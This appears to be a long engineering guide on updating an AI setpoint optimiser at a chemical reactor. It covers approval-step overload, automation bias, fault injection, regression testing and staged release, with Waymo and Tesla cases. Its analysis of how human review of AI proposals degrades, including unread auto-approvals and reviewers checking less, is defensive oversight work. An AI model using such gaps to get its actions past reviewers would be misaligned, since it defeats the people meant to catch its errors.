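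The effect on pay can be large. A worker who knows the old adviser's failures perfectly accepts the other 80 percent of labels and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. If all the new adviser's errors, 15 percent of objects, fall among the labels this worker accepts, the worker gains 4 cents on 65 percent of objects and loses 16 cents on 15 percent, for an average of 0.2 cents. In this extreme case, the worker earns less by relying on knowledge of the old adviser than by accepting every label without looking, which would earn an average of 1 cent.

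Bansal and colleagues then checked whether ordinary training produces such updates. Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. For each of three tasks (predicting repeat offending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital), they trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. Every new model performed better overall, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a much bigger change than most retraining, so a plant would probably see higher scores. By penalizing new errors during training, the researchers could often make an update more compatible with little loss of performance.

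The players found out after every decision whether they had been right, which helped them recover. Plant operators often don't find out, because a bad setpoint may cause no visible trouble. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls the underlying problem "update opacity": users can't easily see how an update has changed a model. Until they correct their understanding of the model, they may make avoidable mistakes.

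Showing people the right examples can help them judge an update. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 online participants corrected the behaviour of a software agent in a simple grid game, then judged whether the updated agent was better. One group watched both versions on the board where they had given their corrections, and another watched them on a board where the two versions' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, the second group chose the better version 72.7 percent of the time. The first group did so only 42.0 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations, so asking operators whether a briefing was helpful won't show whether it worked.

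The participants were not experts and the game was simple, so the percentages don't apply to a control room, but the method is easy to copy. The reactor's engineers could take the 20 recorded situations in which the two optimisers' proposals differ most and go through them with each crew before release. They should include cases where the new version looks worse, so that the briefing doesn't just promote it.

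### How people check a machine's work

Operators may also agree with a wrong proposal because a machine made it, a tendency known as automation bias. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) measured this among people looking for defects in video games. AI assistance generally improved their accuracy, but when the AI misjudged a defect, testers using it were right in 20.3 percent of cases, compared with 32.2 percent for testers working alone. When the AI also described the scene wrongly, the figures were 9.8 and 30.6 percent.

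The last comparison matters for the reactor because the approval screen shows the optimiser's own forecast next to its proposal. If the optimiser's estimate of the cooling is wrong, the forecast will also be wrong, in a way that makes the proposal look sensible. The screen should show the thermometer readings and a forecast from a separate, simpler model, preferably before it shows the proposal.

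Even experts miss many AI errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors, from 29 percent of the smallest to 55 percent of the largest, and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They revised their own ratings about equally often when the AI was right (17 percent) and when it was wrong (21 percent), so noticing an error had little effect on whether they made a revision. To check whether its approval step works, a plant should therefore count refusals rather than ask operators whether they had doubts.

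Neither study involved danger, and people may well be more careful with a reactor than with a video. But these participants had little else to do. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and add to their mental load, which can lead to further mistakes.

### From 6 requests a shift to 90

The old optimiser made about 6 proposals above 2 °C in each 12-hour shift. The new one makes a proposal every minute, and 90 per shift are above 2 °C. Suppose it is also five times as accurate. Here, a proposal is wrong if the plant's instrument readings indicate that it is dangerous. Operators refuse other proposals for reasons only they know, such as planned maintenance.

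With more requests and rarer errors, operators will probably check each proposal less carefully. The calculation assumes that they used to miss 10 percent of wrong proposals and now miss 40 percent:

wrong approvals per year = requests per year × share that are wrong × share of those that operators miss

| | Old optimiser | New optimiser | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per shift | 6 | 90 | 15 |
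| Requests per year (730 shifts) | 4,380 | 65,700 | 15 |
| Share that are wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1/5 |
| Wrong proposals per year | 4.4 | 13.1 | 3 |
| Share that operators miss (assumed) | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Wrong approvals per year | 0.44 | 5.3 | 12 |
| Wrong proposals refused per year | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2 |

A model that is five times as accurate leads to twelve times as many wrong approvals. The cap, the trip and the quench can still keep a wrong approval from causing an accident, but every wrong approval places extra demand on them.

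The last row could mislead a manager into thinking the approval step does more good than before, since operators now refuse twice as many wrong proposals. The wrong approvals are harder to count because nobody recognised them at the time.

The 40 percent is a guess, but even if operators still missed only 10 percent of wrong proposals, there would be 1.3 wrong approvals a year, three times the old figure. If the miss rate rose to 40 percent but requests stayed at 6 a shift, there would be 0.35, slightly fewer than before. The increase in requests therefore matters more than the increase in the miss rate. To keep wrong approvals at the old level, operators would have to miss only about 3 percent of wrong proposals, a third of their old rate, while handling fifteen times as many requests.

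The engineers should also check the accuracy figure by measuring it only on moves above 2 °C, because a model can be excellent at small adjustments and mediocre at large ones.

At two minutes each, 90 reviews take three hours, a quarter of the shift. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes the condition that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Otherwise, some items go unreviewed or each gets a more superficial review. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. The condition is a hypothesis that nobody has calibrated, and Naito intends it for fields such as patent examination, where outsiders can submit as much as they like. A plant is in a better position because its engineers can limit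 how many proposals the optimiser makes.

Approvals also take up much more of the operator's time in the worst hours than the average of a quarter of the shift. During a disturbance, the optimiser may propose a large move every minute. The operator needs two minutes to review each one, so after 20 minutes ten requests are waiting. The newest will wait another 20 minutes for an answer, and by then the temperatures it was based on will be out of date. If the software approves requests after five minutes without an answer, about half of them will eventually go through unread.

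### The San Francisco power cut

A surge of this kind affected the robotaxi company Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's electricity customers and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and then wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog and that the delays added to congestion.

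The first signals failed at about noon but caused the cars no notable trouble. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that requests surged at about 5 pm and that it suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The 1,593 stops include some with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the count doesn't measure the backlog alone.

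Fortune (2025) described cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers deal with each car separately.

People outside the company also had trouble getting through. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that one emergency dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for first responders. City dispatchers called the line 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At a city hearing in March, the company said it had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. That may be enough when cars need help at unrelated times, but during a power cut hundreds need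 it at once.

The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adjusting them to its current scale. The checks still worked, but the fleet had grown, and nobody had reduced the number of requests or added enough capacity for an evening with unusually many of them. An engineer who reviewed each software update separately could easily have missed the problem, because no single update created it.

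Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. According to KQED, the company also revised its procedures for power cuts and improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative couldn't tell the hearing how many people it had added.

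The regional marking partly removes an approval step, since cars will cross some dark intersections that they would previously have asked about. The 7,000 successful crossings are weaker evidence for this change than they seem, because some presumably had a remote worker's confirmation and so don't show what a car does without one. The most useful figure would be how often remote workers told a car not to go, but Waymo's account of the outage doesn't include it. The marking is also a new input that can be wrong, so the company's engineers would need to test what the cars do when a region goes dark before anyone marks it, and when the mark remains after the power returns.

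### Four ways to repair the step

The reactor's engineers can reduce the number of requests, add a second approver, slow the optimiser down, or let an interlock decide. Each estimate below starts from the 13.1 wrong proposals a year that the new optimiser makes, unless the change reduces that number:

| Arrangement | Requests per shift | Wrong proposals that go through per year |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser, step unchanged | 90 | 5.3 |
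| Fewer requests, covering 80% of wrong proposals | 10 | 3.7 |
| Second approver, fully independent | 90, each reviewed twice | 2.1 |
| Interlock that blocks 90% of wrong proposals, no approval | 0 | 1.3 |
| One move every ten minutes | 9 | 0.13 to 0.53 |

The size of a move is a crude measure of its danger. A 3 °C move from 175 °C matters less than a 1 °C move from 189 °C on a hot day. Suppose the engineers instead require approval only for moves that end near the cap or take place while the cooling water is warm, and that this cuts requests to 10 a shift while still covering 80 percent of the wrong proposals. About 1 request in 700 would then be wrong instead of 1 in 5,000, which gives operators more reason to look closely. Even if their miss rate returned to 10 percent, 3.7 wrong proposals a year would go through, most of them unreviewed. Raising the coverage to 95 percent would reduce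 this to 1.9, so the engineers should focus on finding the right conditions for requiring approval.

A second approver helps if the two people judge independently. If each misses 40 percent of bad moves, both miss the same bad move only 16 percent of the time. But if the second person sees that a colleague has already approved a move and agrees out of politeness or haste, the pair still misses 40 percent, and the plant has doubled its review time without catching any more bad moves. The second approver should therefore answer without seeing the first answer.

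A plant might give the approval step to another AI model. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a language model as a reviewer of figures that another model had copied from company accounts. The reviewer caught 32 percent of the defective drafts when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48 percent with three lookups, and all of them with nine. When told how common errors were, it checked more as the error rate rose. A model that is told errors are rare may therefore check less, as a person does, so the plant should fix the number of checks instead of leaving it to the reviewer. Checking numbers against a printed page is also much easier than judging a setpoint, and a reviewer trained on the same plant records as the optimiser may miss the same errors.

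**Slower action** does best in the table. With one move every ten minutes, the new optimiser makes 72 proposals a shift. If one in eight still exceeds 2 °C, the operator gets 9 approval requests. The plant also keeps the benefit of the more accurate model. The range in the table depends on whether operators miss 10 or 40 percent. Slowing the optimiser also restores the pace that several other safeguards relied on. The main objection is that the plant loses the speed it bought the optimiser for. The optimiser might also make larger moves to compensate, which the engineers can check in the simulator.

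An interlock isn't subject to fatigue and doesn't need a queue. It suits dangers that somebody can define as a measurable condition, such as heating while the cooling flow is low. If a move is unsafe because a contractor is about to close a valve, the interlock can't block it unless somebody has entered the work in a system that the interlock reads. The 90 percent in the table is an assumption, and the remaining 10 percent would probably be cases like this.

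The engineers could also combine these changes by using an interlock for the measurable dangers, slowing the optimiser's temperature increases above 185 °C, and keeping human approval for maintenance periods, when operators know things that the instruments don't record.

### When to remove an approval step

An approval step that rarely stops anything can still do harm. The safety case may count it as a protection, which makes other protections seem less necessary. It takes up time operators could spend watching the plant. Waiting for an answer can itself be hazardous, as the San Francisco power cut showed. The step can also be unfair to the person who performs it. Naito cites Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system without real control over it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that human intervention offers limited protection when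 operators lack the information, time or authority to act.

None of this justifies deleting the step without a replacement. At the reactor, even operators who miss 40 percent of wrong proposals stop about 8 of the 13 made each year, and all 13 would go through without the step. A replacement has to stop more than 60 percent of wrong proposals to be an improvement, and it also has to cover the refusals that depended on the operators' own knowledge.

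Before removing an approval step, the engineers should therefore have the following evidence:

- **A measured catch rate.** They mix known wrong proposals into simulated shifts, without telling operators which ones they are. If operators miss 20 out of 50, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 55 percent, so a small exercise gives only a rough answer.
- **A reason for every past refusal.** For each one, the engineers name the safeguard that would stop the same move in future. If they can't name one, the step stays for that kind of move.
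- **Tests of the replacement on realistic cases.** If an interlock blocks 29 different wrong proposals out of 29, the engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that it blocks at least 90 percent, provided the cases resemble real ones. They should include the situations behind past refusals.
- **Independence from the AI component.** An interlock that relies on the optimiser's own forecast will approve the optimiser's mistakes.
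- **A way to bring the step back.** The screen, the procedure and enough trained operators have to remain available, and the engineers decide in advance what would make them restore the step.

A trial period in which the operator and the interlock must both approve each move is a good source of further evidence. Every move that the operator refuses and the interlock would have allowed is a reason to keep the approval step. But the trial can't replace the simulated shifts. Operators refuse about 8 wrong proposals a year, so a three-month trial would produce only about two such refusals. Operators may also check less carefully if they believe the interlock will catch whatever they miss.

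Removing a human approval step may need outside approval, and it gives operators fewer chances to practise judging the process. The engineers also have to recognise other changes that effectively remove the step. Examples include raising the approval threshold and adding a button that approves ten requests at once, since an operator who uses the button has probably not read them. These changes need the same evidence as removing the step outright.

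## Testing the updated system before release

The reactor's engineers now have predictions from the re-examination, such as a 6 °C overshoot when the reactor heats up by 2 °C a minute. Most come from calculations about one safeguard at a time. Before release, the engineers have to test the new optimiser and all five safeguards together and cause some failures on purpose.

### The test sequence

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends raising the realism and the physical danger of tests gradually, and moving on only when the evidence from one stage holds up in the next. For the reactor, the engineers use five stages:

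| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The new optimiser reads last year's instrument records and proposes setpoints | Where its proposals differ from the old version's | How the reactor would have responded |
| Simulation | It controls a simulated reactor | Overshoot, usual temperature and response to disturbances | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
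| Hardware in the loop | The real server, controller and relays receive simulated thermometer signals | Wiring faults, delays and overloaded computers | Real heat and chemistry |
| Silent running | It reads the live instruments beside the old version, but its proposals go only to a log | How it copes with current data and working conditions | The consequences of its proposals |
| Supervised trial | It controls the real reactor within tighter limits, with an operator ready to take over | How the plant and its crew work together | Rare events |

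Replay is quick and takes few resources, but the recorded temperatures depend on what the old optimiser did. Suppose the old optimiser held the reactor at 182 °C one afternoon, and the new version proposes 188 °C when given the same record. Every later reading still comes from a reactor at 182 °C, so the record can't show what would have happened at 188 °C.

Testing a model on its own can also give a poor idea of how the whole system will behave. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined systems in which a search component finds passages of text and a language model uses them to answer questions. It compared an older search component with three newer ones, looking at questions for which only the older one had found a relevant passage. Only 15 to 21 percent of these losses turned a right answer into a wrong one, mainly because the language model had already been getting most of the questions wrong. Where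 it had been right, losing the passage almost always made the answer wrong (in 24 of 24, 33 of 35 and 19 of 20 cases across the three comparisons). Similarly, a worse temperature forecast from the optimiser might do no harm in most hours but a lot of harm in the few when an operator relies on it.

A simulator can feed the results of the new optimiser's decisions back to it. The engineers first need to check the simulator, for instance by running the old optimiser through last year's disturbances and comparing the simulated peaks with the recorded ones. Good agreement near 182 °C doesn't show that the simulator is accurate near 188 °C, where the plant has few records and the new version would operate it most of the time. The engineers also need laboratory measurements of how fast the reaction gives off heat near 188 °C.

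Silent running also tests the updated system on live data, which has gaps, delays and changes in raw material. The silent version should run on its own machine, because the software that enforces the cap shares a server with the optimiser, and a second model on that server could slow the cap software down. The engineers also need to confirm that the silent version has no connection through which it could send a command.

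A supervised trial might start with the cap at 180 °C and an extra operator on duty. A few weeks without problems provide little evidence about rare failures, for the reasons given in the section on scrutiny. If the trial reveals a problem, the engineers add it to the simulated cases and repeat the earlier stages.

### Regressions behind a better average

Two new versions can have the same average score and differ greatly in how many new failures they introduce. Suppose the engineers simulate 200 disturbances and count a case as passed if the temperature stays below 198 °C. The old optimiser passes 180 of them. Two candidates each pass 186:

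| | Old failures corrected | New failures | Cases passed | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 8 | 2 | 186 | 1.1% |
| Candidate B | 18 | 12 | 186 | 6.7% |

*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives a similar example with ten samples, in which two updates change accuracy equally but one causes a single new failure and the other causes three. The engineers should review each new failure individually. If candidate B's 12 failures all involve cooling faults on hot days, they have one serious defect to fix, and the 18 corrections don't make up for it.

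A recent study of breast screening shows how completely a total can hide such changes. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a commercial product on 117,709 past examinations from Norway. The product scores each examination from 1 to 10, with 10 for the highest risk of cancer. Some of the women had cancers that radiologists found at screening, and others had interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed later because the screening had missed them or they had developed since.

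| | Cancers found at screening (737) | Interval cancers (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 10 from the old version | 642 | 90 |
| Score of 10 from the new version | 689 | 89 |
| Rose to 10 | 58 | 23 |
| Fell below 10 | 11 | 24 |

Of the 90 interval cancers that the old version had scored highest, 24 (27 percent) lost that score with the new version. Comparing only the totals would have hidden this change, because they differed by just one. In 20 of the 24 cases, both radiologists had judged the images normal, so the old version's score could have been the only warning. The researchers calculated the scores years afterwards, so no patient's care depended on them, and a high score might not have led to a diagnosis.

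A more accurate model can also perform worse if nobody changes its threshold. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) tested two tuberculosis programs on 12,890 X-rays. The new version of each was more accurate overall. The old version of CAD4TB caught 90 percent of cases at a threshold of 62. The new version needed a threshold of 50 to do the same, and at 58 it caught only 88 percent. A clinic that upgraded and kept 62 would therefore miss more patients than before. For the other program, qXR, the threshold only moved from 61 to 60. Because the change differs between programs, a clinic can't tell whether its old threshold is still suitable without testing it.

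After an update, engineers have to repeat the easy test cases as well as the borderline ones, because the old version's confidence does not reliably predict which cases will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* examined five updates that each raised average accuracy. On one set of short programming tasks, the new versions failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 tasks that the old ones had solved. Low confidence from the old model helped to predict the broken answers on multiple-choice questions, but it was less useful for mathematics and programming. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* also notes that a model can get cases wrong after an update that it previously handled with high confidence.

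### Making the updated system fail on purpose

The new optimiser might behave so well in testing that no safeguard ever has to act. The engineers would then not learn whether the safeguards work with it. They need to create the dangerous conditions themselves, a method called fault injection.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists faults worth injecting, including biased sensors, wrong timestamps, slow processing, worn actuators, lost network connections, low power and overheated processors. It recommends measuring whether the system detects each fault, contains it and then moves to a suitable reduced mode. A general list is a good start, but the impact analysis is a better guide because it shows what this particular update could break. For each possibly broken assumption, the engineers choose a fault that would make it false:

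| Injected fault | Safeguard that should act | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A stand-in for the optimiser asks for 195 °C | Cap | The setpoint that reaches the controller |
| The main cooling fails and the optimiser signals a fault | Conventional controller | The highest and lowest temperatures |
| The optimiser's calculation freezes | Watchdog, then conventional controller | The time without a working controller |
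| The shared thermometer sticks at 182 °C while the reactor heats up | Trip | The true temperature when the relay opens |
| The trip's own thermometer passes 200 °C, with no reactants in the vessel | Quench | The time until the test liquid arrives |
| Eight moves of 1.9 °C arrive in eight minutes | Approval step | Whether the setpoint moves too far before anyone responds |

The stuck thermometer is an especially informative test because switching to the conventional controller would not help. That controller reads the same thermometer as the optimiser, and only the trip has an independent reading. A plausible wrong reading is usually more dangerous than a missing one, because the software recognises a missing signal and raises an alarm. An engineer who injected only obvious faults, such as a broken wire, could therefore miss this problem.

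A well-trained optimiser won't produce the bad commands needed to test the interlocks and limits, so a small stand-in program proposes the worst commands it can, at the same rate as the new optimiser.

The engineers also have to bypass some safeguards to test others. With the cap in place, the stand-in may never push the reactor to 200 °C, so the trip would not be tested. They can switch the cap off in the simulator, or on the real plant with no reactants, and check that the trip acts. Then they restore the cap and test it again, because a bypass left in place by mistake would stop the cap from working.

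The engineers should also vary the severity of the faults they inject, because safeguards have thresholds and a fault just below one may pass unnoticed for months. For example, they should inject thermometer errors of 1, 3, 5 and 10 °C rather than only the largest. They should also combine faults that could plausibly occur together, such as a cooling failure while the server is at full load. They judge coverage by the number of mechanisms they have tested, not the number of runs.

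### A promotion gate, a rollback and a shield in a robot study

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how well several of these protections worked on a simulated robot system whose skills they repeatedly retrained. They tested a promotion gate and a rollback on a task in which two robot arms fit a peg into a hole.

Each training run had 13 rounds, and each round produced a new version. In three of the rounds, the researchers replaced the new version with a damaged one, which they made by adding random noise to all its parameters. Four runs gave twelve damaged versions for each way of handling updates:

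- The gate tested the new version and the one in service on 30 fresh trials each. It let the new version through only if its average reward, a score for progress on the task, was no more than 10 percent lower.
- The rollback system released every version, then restored the previous one if the reward fell more than 15 percent below the median of the last three rounds.
- For comparison, a third system released every version and had neither protection.

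| | Damaged versions caught | Average loss of reward when a damaged version appeared | Undamaged versions rejected or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 12 of 12 | None | 22.5% |
| Rollback | 9 of 12 | 17.6% | None |
| Neither | None | 14.5% | None |

The gate's perfect record is less impressive because the researchers chose enough noise to push the damaged versions well past the gate's limit. Each lost between 16 and 36 percent of its reward. The 22.5 percent figure is more informative, although it varied from zero in two runs to 40 and 50 percent in the others. Some of the rejected versions may really have been worse, since ordinary training can also damage a model.

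Chance probably accounts for part of the rejections. Suppose two versions are equally good and the reward varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 40 percent of its average. If each version has n trials, the difference between their average rewards has a standard error of

0.4 × √(2/n)

With 30 trials each, this is about 10 percent. A gate with a 10 percent limit would reject an equally good version about 17 percent of the time, and would about as often accept one that is actually 20 percent worse. With 120 trials each, both errors fall to about 3 percent. Loosening the limit would also reject fewer good versions, but it would accept more bad ones.

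Such a gate has two problems that more trials don't solve. It compares averages, so it would treat candidates A and B from the earlier example alike. It also compares each version only with the one in service, so small losses can add up over several updates (see the section on outside approval).

The rollback caught every damaged version in three of the four runs. In the other run it missed all three, because their losses of 6.0, 9.5 and 13.4 percent were too small to trigger it. When the researchers varied the amount of noise, the milder levels never triggered a rollback. Any loss below the limit can therefore continue indefinitely. A rollback also acts only after the bad version has been in control, which is too late if the first failure can injure someone.

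The shield was meant to check every command against a speed limit, the edges of the workspace, a forbidden zone and a force limit. Qin and colleagues tested it by injecting unsafe commands during six tasks, running 50 trials of each task with the shield on and 50 with it off. The shield removed 98 to 100 percent of safety violations on the five one-armed tasks, but only 35 percent on the two-armed task, because it monitored just one of the arms. The robot completed none of the tasks with the shield on.

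The shield had prevented violations mostly by stopping the robot. The forbidden zone was in the middle of the workspace, where the arm had to move, and the software widened it by 8 centimetres on each side. Whenever the arm was inside the zone, the shield replaced the whole command with zeros. It zeroed 75 to 100 percent of commands, depending on the task.

In the original evaluation software, the shield also read the arm's position from a data field that no other program filled in. It therefore always received the default value, a point at the centre of the forbidden zone, and would have blocked every command wherever the arm was. The researchers corrected this for the six-task test, but the badly placed zone alone was enough to stop the robot. The force limit was also faulty, because it measured no force and acted as a second speed limit.

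Nobody had noticed these faults because the original experiment recorded violations, blocked commands and computing time but not completed tasks, so a shield that blocked everything would have scored best.

The zero success rate is weak evidence that the shield was stopping the robot, because five of the six tasks had no successes with the shield off either. Untrained models controlled the robot in four of those five. On the sixth, a two-armed task, success fell from 2 percent to zero with the shield on, a difference of one trial in 50. The share of discarded commands is much stronger evidence.

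The study covers one simulated system, and its gate and rollback results come from four training runs on one task. The three missed rollbacks all happened in one run, so they aren't independent failures. The damage was also artificial random noise throughout the model, which tends to lower overall performance, while a real update may damage the model's response to one rare situation and leave its average performance unchanged. The study doesn't measure how often a gate would catch that, so its percentages shouldn't be used to predict results at a plant. The mistakes in the shield are easier to generalise from, because any team that counts only violations could make them.

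### Two checks for every safeguard

Qin and colleagues conclude that testing a safeguard requires evidence that it acted and evidence that the system still works. The wiring fault shows that checking whether the safeguard acted has to include checking its inputs, because a shield can act thousands of times on a position the arm has never been in.

To check the inputs, the engineers change the quantity a sensor measures and confirm that the safeguard's software registers the same change. For example, they warm the thermometer by 5 °C and confirm that the software's reading rises by 5 °C. A reading that never changes, or is exactly zero, suggests that the software is using a default value. They then compare the reading with a separate instrument. They have to run these checks on the installed system after the update, because a new version can break the connection between the sensor and the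 safeguard by renaming a data field.

To check that the updated system still works, the engineers run it through a past period of operation they know was safe and productive. The safeguards should hardly ever intervene. Qin and colleagues recommend doing this before any test with injected faults, because a safeguard that blocks everything will pass all of those tests.

One number can combine safety with useful work. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls it the safe-success rate:

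safe-success rate = trials completed without an unacceptable violation / all trials

Suppose the engineers simulate 200 ordinary shifts with the cap switched off, with it working, and with a wiring fault that makes it block every move. A shift succeeds if the plant meets its production target and is unsafe if the temperature goes above 196 °C.

| Outcome | Cap off | Cap working | Cap blocking every move |
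|---|---|---|---|
| Target met, safe | 170 | 188 | 0 |
| Target missed, safe | 5 | 11 | 200 |
| Target met, unsafe | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Target missed, unsafe | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe shifts | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe-success rate | 85% | 94% | 0% |

The faulty cap has the fewest unsafe shifts of the three but the lowest safe-success rate. That rate counts a slight excess of temperature and an explosion as equal violations, so the engineers still need to look at the worst outcomes separately. The rate is also suitable only for shifts in which the plant should keep running. After a total cooling failure, the plant should shut down, so a version that met its production target would have failed the test.

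### Acceptance criteria for the reactor

The engineers write down both checks for each safeguard, with a limit that the new version has to meet:

| Safeguard | It acts on true inputs | The plant still works | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | The stand-in asks for 195 °C and the controller receives 190 °C | The cap changes no proposals in a month of known good operation | The reactor peaks at 196 °C or less |
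| Trip | Warming its thermometer past 200 °C opens the relay | No trips in a simulated normal month | At most two demands when the simulator repeats the last ten years of disturbances |
| Conventional controller | It takes over in a simulated cooling failure, and its readings match a separate thermometer | It holds 175 °C for a shift, then hands back smoothly | The temperature stays above 165 °C and below 200 °C |
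| Quench | The test liquid arrives after the trip's thermometer passes 200 °C | The valve stays shut in normal operation | The liquid arrives before the reactor would pass 202 °C |
| Approval step | Every planted wrong proposal produces a request that shows the true instrument readings | Operators approve good moves before they go out of date | At most 10 requests a shift, and operators miss at most 5 of 50 planted errors |

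The engineers set the limits before they see any results, as they would under a predetermined change control plan. A version has to meet every limit to be released, because a very good result for the cap can't make up for a trip that doesn't work.

They also keep some simulated disturbances secret from the optimiser's developers. If the developers retrain a version on the cases it failed, it will probably pass those cases next time without being safer in general. Qin and colleagues cite a study of robot training in which the version that scored best on the tasks used for selection did not score best on tasks the researchers had held back.

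By the earlier calculations, the old optimiser should meet the limits for all five safeguards. The new one, as delivered, should fail all five, because it heats the reactor faster, runs it hotter and sends operators far more requests.

The engineers can restrict the update instead of rejecting it. They can limit it to heating by 2 °C a minute and making one move every ten minutes, and hold the usual temperature at 182 °C. It should then meet the numerical limits for the equipment and make about 9 requests a shift, though only a test with real crews can show how many planted errors they miss. The plant would get more accurate proposals but little of the hoped-for extra production. To see whether they can recover some of that production, the engineers can repeat the simulations at 183 °C and 184 °C and count how many of the recorded disturbances reach the trip temperature.

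## Releasing the update, watching it and recording the decision

Suppose the restricted optimiser, which makes one move every ten minutes and heats the reactor by at most 2 °C a minute, has stayed within every limit in testing. The installation can still go wrong, and some faults appear only on the real reactor, so the engineers release the update in small steps that they can stop.

### The release in order

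1. **Decide what will halt the release.** The engineers write down the warning signals and their limits before installation. Once the new version is running and making more product, people tend to find harmless explanations for a warning.
2. **Reach a safe state.** The conventional controller takes over and holds the reactor at 175 °C before anyone touches the optimiser's server. A car should normally be parked.
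3. **Install a matching set.** The model, its settings and the safeguards' software must be the versions that passed the tests together. A technician compares file fingerprints, which are short codes that change if any part of a file changes. Without this check, the new model could end up with the old model's confidence threshold.
4. **Restart and recheck.** The engineers restart the server, wake it from standby and repeat the quickest acceptance tests, such as having the stand-in program ask for 195 °C.
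5. **Start small.** A fleet owner updates a few machines first. The plant has only one reactor, so its engineers start with narrow limits and hold the cap at 185 °C for a month.
6. **Widen one limit at a time.** If no halt signal appears, the cap returns to 190 °C. Raising the usual temperature from 182 °C to 183 °C comes later as a separate change, so that the engineers can tell which step caused any problem.

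### Tesla's October 2021 update

A 2021 Tesla update shows why the restart check and the size of the first stage matter. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the company released the update late on Saturday 23 October to drivers testing its "Full Self-Driving" beta, a driver-assistance system. When a car woke from a standby mode, the new software could break communication between two computer chips. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently and sometimes gave negative speeds for other vehicles. This could trigger false collision warnings and emergency braking, and a car behind might then hit the Tesla.

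Drivers began reporting false alerts on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it. On affected cars, it switched off the warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier software version, or did both. The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Fixes Full Self-Driving Beta Software Issue* (2021) quotes Elon Musk announcing a temporary return from version 10.3 to 10.2. By Sunday evening, Tesla's engineers had reproduced the fault. They tested a fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning, switching the two functions back on in each car that installed it. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

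The response was fast, but Tesla's chronology begins with customer complaints and mentions no automatic signal. The first stage was also large. The recall covered 11,728 cars, and Tesla received 39 reports that were or might have been related, about one for every 300 cars. At that rate, and if all the cars were equally likely to have the fault, a first stage of 100 cars would have had a 28 percent chance of producing a report in those two days, and a stage of 1,000 would have had a 96 percent chance. A stage of 1,000 would probably have revealed the fault while exposing less than a tenth as many drivers. An automatic count of emergency braking might have needed fewer cars, because many drivers never report a false alert.

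### Signals that come before accidents

Accidents are too rare to guide a release. In the earlier calculation, the unrestricted optimiser caused about 440 demands on the trip for each accident, and the first demand would probably come within months. Near misses, such as temperature peaks a few degrees below the trip point, are even more common.

The quickest signals come from monitoring the assumptions in the safety case. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) recommends going through the safety case and building a monitor for each condition that would invalidate the argument if it changed. For example, if developers trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, a monitor should detect when a child is speaking. The paper also recommends counting events that tend to precede accidents, such as emergency stops and handovers to a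 human driver.

For the reactor's first month, the engineers might choose these signals:

| Signal | Expected in a month if all is well | Halt the release if there are |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a usual temperature above 183 °C | 0 | 1 or more |
| Peaks above 194 °C | 0.25 | 2 or more |
| Trips | 0.01 | 1 or more |
| Handovers after a fault signal | 0.6 | 3 or more |
| Proposals that operators refuse | 11 | Fewer than 5 or more than 20 |

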